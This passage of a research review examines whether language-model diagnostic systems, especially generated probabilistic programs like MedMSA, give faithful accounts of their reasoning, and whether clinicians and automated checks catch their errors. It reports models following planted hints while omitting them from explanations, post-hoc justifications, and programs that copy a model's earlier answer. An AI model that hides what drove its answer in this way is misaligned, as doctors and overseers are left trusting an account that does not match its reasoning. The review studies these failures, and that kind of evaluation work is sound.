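A model may mention the hint in its private reasoning but not in the answer the doctor reads. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Closed models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini give developers at most a summary of that earlier reasoning (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*).

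Some of a model's computation may not appear in any text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that meaningless filler raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 46% to 57% on one task and from 72% to 82% on another. The filler contained no reasoning, so a reader could not have learned from it how the model found the additional correct answers.

### The same tests on medical questions

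In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 86% to 92% correctly. The researchers then added a hint naming a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. About half of Claude's explanations mentioned the hint, and almost none of the other two models' explanations did.

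Leaving the hint out of the explanation is a more serious fault than following it. A model might reasonably trust whoever wrote the question, but a doctor would mistake the explanation for an independent medical argument when the model had mostly been told what to conclude.

In a second test, the models listed up to five reasoning steps, each quoting a few words from the question. Afolabi and colleagues blacked out the quoted words for one step at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they interpret as a sign that many explanations were justifications after the fact. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls this the closest existing approach to measuring faithfulness in clinical reasoning.

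But a probabilistic program could fail this test as well. Suppose a program considers two diseases and starts with odds of 1 to 2 for the first. Two findings each multiply those odds by 10, which gives 50 to 1, or 98%. Without one of the findings, the odds are 5 to 1, or 83%. Blacking out either finding therefore leaves the first disease as the answer, although the program used both. A fairer test would check whether the probability changes.

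In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical questions and checked whether models' answers and reasoning changed. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered a question about preventing acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model gave the same answer and its reasoning still discussed the acute form. Across 11 open models, 72.9% of such edits left the answer unchanged and produced no detected change in the reasoning.

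That figure overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually fine, and an explanation can reasonably omit a detail that doesn't affect the answer. The models were also mostly small and old. The hint tests are better evidence because the researchers know that the hint changed the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

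### Whether stated probabilities match decisions

Even if a model's explanation is unreliable, its stated probability might still be a good summary of what it has concluded about the patient. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing models' stated probabilities with their decisions.

The study used four diagnostic tasks. Two used real data, one on structural heart disease in people who had had an electrocardiogram and the other on diabetes. The other two were about fever and crying in children, and used patients generated from Bayesian networks that a pediatric expert had built. The models tested were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning.

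In each task, a model estimated the probability of the condition for each of 200 cases. In a separate conversation, where it couldn't see that estimate, it received the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers repeated this five times per case.

Their first test asks whether the decision carries information about the patient that the stated probability leaves out. If the probability summarizes everything relevant that the model has picked up, then

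P(disease | stated probability, decision) = P(disease | stated probability)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model is perfectly calibrated for this group. Suppose it also diagnoses the disease in 40 of the patients, and 20 of those 40 have it (50%), compared with 10 of the other 60 (17%). The diagnoses distinguish between patients to whom the model gave the same probability, so a doctor who saw only the probabilities would miss the difference in risk between the two groups.

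All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To see how much information was missing, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict who had the condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much the decision reduced the prediction error:

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
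|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are imperfect summaries but that the gaps are small for the strongest models. That conclusion is fair on average, but less so for heart disease, where even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out a noticeable amount. All of these models are well behind current models, so the gaps may be smaller now.

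A gap also doesn't prove that a model was withholding information. If its stated probability varies randomly between conversations, that variation obscures some of the information, and a decision based on the same evidence can supply part of what is missing. Rounding the probability to the nearest 10% would have a similar effect.

The second test is whether a model's decisions change with the probability it states. One model might diagnose a disease at 20% and another only at 60%, and neither is necessarily wrong. But in both cases, a higher probability should shift the model's decisions toward choices that make more sense if the patient has the disease. The researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five groups, from low to high, and checked whether any consistent set of preferences could explain how the choices changed from group to group.

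In nine of the 16 combinations, the choices clearly shifted in the right direction. Six results were compatible with no shift between some of the groups, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, shifted in the wrong direction. So the probabilities usually had some relation to the models' choices. However, Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

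Another test checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If half of a group of patients smoke, and a disease affects 20% of the smokers and 10% of the others, it must affect 15% of the whole group. The models often broke this rule by a wide margin, including models that had done well on the other tests. A probabilistic program with exact inference always follows it.

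A program also has no separate decision that could reveal more than its posterior. But many systems do more than compute a posterior. In *ProbMedTOD*, for example, a language model consults the network and then makes the diagnosis itself, so it could largely ignore the probabilities that a doctor is reading. Researchers could run both of these tests on such a system.

### What running a program guarantees

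Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed running code to address unfaithful explanations. In one of their examples, a language model solved a word problem about a boy who sells Lego sets to buy video games. The last step of its written reasoning reached $200, but it then answered "0". The correct answer is 2, and nothing in the reasoning led to 0.

"Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" describes a method with two stages. A language model translates the question into code, with comments in English, and then an interpreter or other solver runs the code to get the answer. The code is a faithful explanation because the answer comes from running it. Using a solver also made the answers more accurate. On a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy fell by 51 percentage points when the language model had to work out the answer itself after writing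 the code. The model was Codex, which is now very old, so the loss would probably be much smaller with a current model.

MedMSA also separates translation from solving, and it has the same limit. Lyu and colleagues guarantee only the solving stage and describe the translation stage as "still opaque", because the code doesn't show why the language model wrote it that way. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar method for logic problems, claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

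A correct answer doesn't show that the translation was sound. Lyu and colleagues asked people to review the reasoning behind correct answers. The reviewers approved more than 90% of it for math problems, but only 67% for a set of yes-or-no questions that needed general knowledge. In one case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India, an error a reader could find.

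### Numbers written to suit a diagnosis

A more serious problem arises if the language model favors a diagnosis first and then writes a program that supports it. Suppose it has already settled on a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) for Sean, the teenage athlete with the clicking chest. It could write that a sports injury causes the noise 1% of the time instead of 20%, which would raise the probability of pneumothorax from 30% to 82%. If it had settled on a sports injury, it could give pneumothorax a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.01, which would lower that probability from 30% to 4%.

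Neither number looks absurd, and the arithmetic is correct both times. The program would show the calculation accurately, but not that the model reached its conclusion before choosing the numbers. This needn't involve intent to deceive, since a model that already leans toward a diagnosis might rate the numbers that support it as more plausible.

MedMSA can count the same evidence twice because the language model reads the whole case before it writes the priors. In the published sketch for Sean, the model lists pneumothorax as a possible cause of the noise before it writes any numbers. If the noise leads the model to write a higher prior for pneumothorax, the program counts the noise twice, once in the prior and again in the `condition` line.

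The published weight for pneumothorax is far above the rate in the general population, as one would expect if this had happened. But it could equally be a reasonable guess for young people who see a doctor about chest pain. The weights in the programs for the other three vignettes might have shown which explanation is right, but none of those programs includes pneumothorax.

The closest direct evidence comes from scheduling problems and puzzles. Amonkar and colleagues asked three reasoning models to write programs that would find the solution, and told them not to solve the problems themselves. In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the model started solving the problem anyway before it wrote the program. Most of the programs computed the answer from scratch, but 9% of those that ran took some or all of it from the model's earlier reasoning. Some of these programs printed the answer, while others set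 part of it in advance or searched in an order that led to it.

Programs that simply printed the model's earlier answer also repeated its mistakes. When that answer was wrong, all 19 of these programs were wrong, while 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search were correct. Testing the output could not distinguish the printed answers from real solutions when the earlier answer was right, because they passed every check.

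It's reassuring that copying was rare, but diagnosis gives a model more freedom than scheduling does. A scheduling problem states when each person is available, and a program that changes those times is plainly wrong. MedMSA's language model isn't given the probability that a sports injury makes a chest click, so it has to supply one, and many different numbers would look plausible.

If a language model picks a diagnosis before it writes its probabilities, how much that matters depends on whether a doctor can check them. If the model wrote 0.01 to favor a collapsed lung, a doctor can still compare the number with published rates and correct it. A written explanation that omits a hint contains no such number to correct. But some figures have not been measured in any study, such as how often a sports injury makes this noise. For those, a doctor has to rely on the model's judgment, so it matters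 a great deal whether the model had already picked a diagnosis.

### An experiment with an irrelevant hint

The hint test could be adapted to find out. Researchers would have a language model write many programs for Sean's case, then the same number with a medically irrelevant sentence added to the case, such as "The last patient in this room had a collapsed lung." They would compare how often the programs include pneumothorax, what prior they give it and how strongly they link it to the noise. A third set, with a hint about another disease, would show whether any differences depend on the particular hint or appear whenever the text changes.

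If the hint only made more programs include pneumothorax, it might help by reminding the model of a disease it had overlooked. A higher prior for pneumothorax would be harder to justify. If the average prior rose from 0.01 to 0.03 and no line of code mentioned the last patient, the programs would not show the reason for the change. If a program instead had a separate line that treated the last patient as evidence, a doctor could see that line and delete it.

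The experiment would need many more attempts than MedMSA's 20 per vignette. Researchers would need about 100 working programs with the hint and 100 without to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share that include pneumothorax. They should also ask the same language model for direct diagnoses with and without the hint, to learn whether writing a program increases or reduces the hint's influence.

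Collins and colleagues report no such test and leave the effect of changing their prompts to future work. Published tests of this kind on diagnostic programs are hard to find, although someone may have run one.

It may also be possible to prevent models from solving the problems themselves. When Amonkar and colleagues warned them against it, the amount of solving fell by only about a quarter. It fell by 97%, with no loss of accuracy, when the researchers replaced the names, times and places with placeholders and supplied the real values only when the program ran.

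A medical system could do something similar. The language model would read the whole case to list the candidate diseases, since it needs the findings for that. In a new conversation, it would estimate how common each disease is among teenage athletes who see a doctor, without being told what is wrong with Sean. It would then estimate how often each disease causes each of 20 findings, without being told which of them he has.

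A reusable model already has this protection if its builders fix the probabilities before the patient arrives, as Kesmen and colleagues do with their table. The language model then couldn't adjust the estimates to fit a diagnosis it had already chosen for Sean, though they could still be inaccurate.

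## Whether clinicians and automated tests find the errors in practice

A language model will get some numbers wrong even if it estimates them without knowing the diagnosis, and readable code protects the patient only if a person or an automated test catches those errors. The closest experiments on whether people catch a computer's mistakes used apartment prices, medical images and written cases. None had clinicians read a probabilistic program, so the evidence is indirect.

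### A visible formula for apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked laypeople to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

The main test of error detection was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added the full $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula had everything they needed to work this out, but in three of the four experiments they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see it:

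| Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct the price less? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes |
| 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No |
| 800 | Some people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked how strange the apartment was because the visible formula gave them too much to take in. The fourth experiment supports this, because a warning about the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference. A diagnostic system could likewise point out what is unusual about a patient before showing the doctor any code.

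Participants who saw the simplest formula, which used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage, were better at predicting its output, but this didn't help them notice when the output was wrong. A visible formula with eight features gave the worst results in the first two experiments. Sean's shortened program contains eight numbers even though it covers only one symptom.

The participants earned $1 to $2.50 for estimating prices, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the formula. A doctor auditing a program would be looking for faults and would know the subject far better. But a doctor with patients waiting is mainly trying to reach a diagnosis, and in that respect is more like the participants than like an auditor.

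### Clinicians with a biased model

A trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and saw an AI model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. The researchers had trained some of the models to be biased, for example to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

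Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without a heat map and by 4.4 with one. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The heat maps didn't reverse this drop, even when they highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density.

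A bias would be much easier to question in a program than in a heat map. A doctor looking at a heat map has to guess that highlighted bone means the model is responding to age, while in a program the same bias might appear as `age >= 80 ? 0.9 : 0.3`. The trial shows that evidence of an error doesn't always help the clinicians who see it, but it doesn't show that doctors would miss biased code. Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

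### Doctors with faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included lessons on evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

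Doctors given AI recommendations with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants did. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

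Experience only partly protects clinicians from accepting wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust later ones. A program generator that is usually right could have the same effect.

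The format of the advice may also affect whether clinicians catch errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some had no help, while others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the same wrong answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the justification was also wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning repeated the error about 30% of the time.

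Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time, about as rarely as those who saw step-by-step reasoning. The result therefore doesn't clearly count against MedMSA, which also outputs a ranked list, or in favor of showing the reasoning. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format. Its first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with the reasoning, so the list's errors may have been harder to spot. Step-by-step reasoning raised overall accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, but its advantage over the other formats disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

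A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens by running an AI assistant in the background of some consultations without showing the doctor its suggestions. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion agreed with it 55.8% of the time, and doctors who couldn't see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. With only 13 doctors and 260 consultations, the difference could be due to chance. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

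AI help can mislead doctors in some cases and still benefit them overall. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a customized GPT-4 with 70 American doctors. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they then consulted the AI, and 85% when they saw its answer first. Among those who consulted it second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, AI help raised accuracy on difficult kidney cases from 37.2% to 57.5%, and doctors rarely abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

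If doctors reliably rejected the AI's errors and accepted its correct answers, they should do better with it than it does alone. They didn't in either trial. The AI alone averaged 87% in Everett and colleagues' trial, and GPT-5 alone scored 77.1% on the kidney cases, about 20 points more than the doctors who used it. A program might help doctors judge when to follow the AI's advice, but that needs testing.

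### The time and skill that code requires

Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent about 11 minutes on each case. If a doctor took five minutes to read each of the ten programs run for Sean's clicking chest, checking them all would take 50 minutes, and the next patient's case would have new programs to check. A reusable model avoids this because it can be audited once and then used for every patient.

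Most doctors can't read WebPPL. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to a computer when its output is harder to check. Showing doctors code they can't follow might therefore make them trust its output more, because they know the assumptions are available and may suppose that someone has checked them.

Supporters can reply that doctors don't need to see the code. Software could show the priors and likelihoods in a table, or draw a diagram with arrows from each disease to the symptoms it causes. A lung specialist could then object to a number without knowing how to program, and would notice a missing arrow more easily than a missing line of code.

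The table and the code may disagree. If a language model writes the table, it can make a mistake there too, as it did when it listed Sean's ailment as depending on his symptoms. Ordinary software that copies the numbers out of the code is safer, because specialists can test it once. But even an exact copy can mislead. In the version of Sean's program with mismatched spellings, a copied table would show a sports injury causing the noise 20% of the time, although it never causes the noise when the program runs.

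The software can avoid this problem by running the program and counting the results. With the `condition` line removed, 100,000 simulated patients would look roughly like this:

| Ailment | Patients | With the noise | With the noise, if the spellings don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 48 | 5 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax | 4,760 | 4,284 | 4,284 |
| Sports injury | 47,596 | 9,519 | 0 |
| Other | 47,596 | 476 | 476 |

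A doctor who knows that an injured rib can click would question the zero for sports injuries. But the table leaves out the `condition` lines, so the doctor also needs a list of the findings the program uses.

### Four checks that don't depend on a reader

Software can check the simulated patients. If a hospital has suitable records, the software can compare how often each disease and symptom appears in the simulation and in the records. Sean's program gives the noise to 14% of its simulated patients. An emergency department's records would probably show that this is far too many. Simulation can also reveal impossible combinations of symptoms. For example, a program that treats coughing and coughing up blood as independent will generate patients who cough up blood but have no cough.

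Software can also change each number in turn and check whether the most likely diagnosis changes. In Sean's program, the most likely diagnosis is a sports injury. Pneumothorax would overtake it if any one of three numbers were wrong by a factor of about 2.2: the weight for pneumothorax, the weight for a sports injury, or the chance that a sports injury causes the noise. Either of the two numbers for "other" would have to be wrong by a factor of 20 to change the top diagnosis, and the weight for a heart attack by a factor of 2,000. No possible value for either of the remaining two numbers would put pneumothorax or a heart attack first. A doctor with time to look up only three numbers could use these results to choose the first three.

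This check has two weaknesses. The top diagnosis can stay the same while a dangerous alternative becomes much more likely. For example, doubling the program's weight for pneumothorax from 0.01 to 0.02 leaves a sports injury in first place but raises the probability of pneumothorax from 30% to 46%. The software should therefore also report large changes in the probability of a serious disease. Changing one number at a time also misses errors that change the top diagnosis only in combination. If the weight for pneumothorax were 1.5 times too low and the chance of a sports injury causing the noise were 1.5 times too high, correcting both would put pneumothorax first, but correcting only one would not.

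A third check adds a finding that should make a disease more likely and tests whether the disease's probability rises. In Sean's program, the clicking noise raises the probability of pneumothorax from 5% to 30%, as it should. If the `condition` line is commented out with two slashes, the probability stays at 5% and the program fails the check. A program that leaves out pneumothorax also fails, so the check would have flagged six of the ten programs for the clicking case.

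Someone has to specify which findings should raise the probability of which diseases. If the language model that wrote the program also writes the tests, it may omit pneumothorax from both. A hospital could instead have specialists write a few hundred of these expectations once and apply them to every program, which would give generated programs some of the benefit of a shared audit. The tests check only the direction of a change, so a program in which the noise raised the probability of pneumothorax from 5% to 6% would pass.

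Finally, a second language model can review the code. Language models were good at repairing visible errors in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and a reviewer might also name a disease that the first model omitted. But it may have the same gaps in its knowledge, and seeing the first answer could influence it. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't, even though it was instructed to analyze the case independently first. It would be safer to have the reviewer list possible diagnoses from Sean's own description before it receives the program.

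The next table lists some of the faults in the different versions of Sean's program and shows what each of the four checks could find. The entries come from working through the code, so they don't measure how often a check would succeed in a hospital.

| Fault | Simulated patients | Changed numbers | Added finding | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled `condition` line | No | Yes, changing the chance of the noise has no effect | Yes | Probably |
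| Mismatched spellings | Yes | Yes, some numbers have no effect | No, the noise still raises pneumothorax | Probably |
| Pneumothorax missing | No | No | Yes, if a test covers it | Possibly |
| Prior too high for this clinic | Yes, with local records | No | No | Possibly |
| Only one ailment allowed | Yes, nobody has two | No | Yes, if a test covers a bruised rib | Probably |
| Timing of the noise left out | No | No | No | Only if it reads Sean's own words |

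### What *RefineStat* checks

*RefineStat* tests a different set of automatic checks on programs that small language models write in PyMC. As the model writes, software checks that each statement is valid code, that PyMC has the probability distribution it names, and that the distribution accepts the settings the model gives it. The model has to rewrite any statement that fails.

Without these checks, 10% to 11% of the programs ran. Checking only the grammar of the code raised this to 21%, and the full system raised it to 45% to 50%. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters and are now old, so current models would probably gain less.

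The software then runs the finished program and applies seven tests, and the program must pass at least five. Most check for signs that the sampling algorithm has failed. One compares several separate runs of the algorithm and gives a value near 1 if they agree. If the program fails too many tests, the language model first rewrites the part that links the unknown quantities to the data. If that doesn't work after two attempts, it rewrites the priors.

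One dataset shows why these tests are useful. A program that Llama 3 wrote without help appeared to predict the data much better than the full system's program. But a measure of disagreement between its runs was 4.13 instead of 1, so its prediction score could not be trusted. Someone who compared only the prediction scores would have chosen the wrong program.

MedMSA could use the checks on individual statements, but the seven tests would help it little. Five detect problems in a kind of sampling that MedMSA doesn't use. The other two estimate how well a program predicts each data point from the rest, and a program for one patient has no data from other patients. A reusable model with data from many patients could benefit more.

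The experiments covered five datasets, including one on deaths and other failures in infant heart surgery, but none involved diagnosing a patient. The checks also can't establish whether a medical assumption is true. Sean's prior for pneumothorax is a valid number in a valid line of code, so the checks would not reject it.

### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, whether a doctor can check software's advice affects whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some programs that advise clinicians, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets it. The FDA issued the current version on January 29, 2026, replacing one from earlier that month. The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes what the agency expects of developers.

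To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It can't analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms or a single laboratory result. It must support the decisions of a health professional, so a symptom checker for patients wouldn't qualify. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

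A readable program seems well suited to the last criterion, but code alone probably wouldn't satisfy it. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether they apply to the patient. It also advises developers to put the most relevant information first to avoid information overload. A short list of the numbers that could change Sean's diagnosis would fit this advice better than ten complete programs. The guidance accepts machine learning as a possible method and doesn't require readable code, so a well-documented black box might also qualify.

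The numbers in MedMSA's programs would be a problem because the FDA says that software remains a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. A prior that a language model made up has no such source, though a prior from a published study of young people with chest pain might. A developer would also need to validate the whole pipeline, because a program newly written for one patient has no validation results of its own.

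Software for emergencies is even less likely to escape FDA regulation. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the last criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that people are more likely to rely too much on automated suggestions when they have to act urgently. In one of its examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can escape regulation, but it remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Collins and colleagues designed MedMSA for quick decisions such as whether a patient is having a heart attack, so the FDA would probably regulate that use no matter how readable the code was.

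A version for routine appointments would have a better chance of avoiding regulation. Under the guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, provided that it meets the other criteria and a clinician makes the final decision.

The FDA says that developers may sometimes need to test whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. For generated programs, such a test could plant errors in some of the programs and give clinicians only as much time as they would have in a clinic. Researchers should count both the errors that clinicians find and the correct numbers that they change. They should also include a comparison group that sees only the final probabilities, since an experienced clinician may reject a wrong diagnosis without looking at the code.
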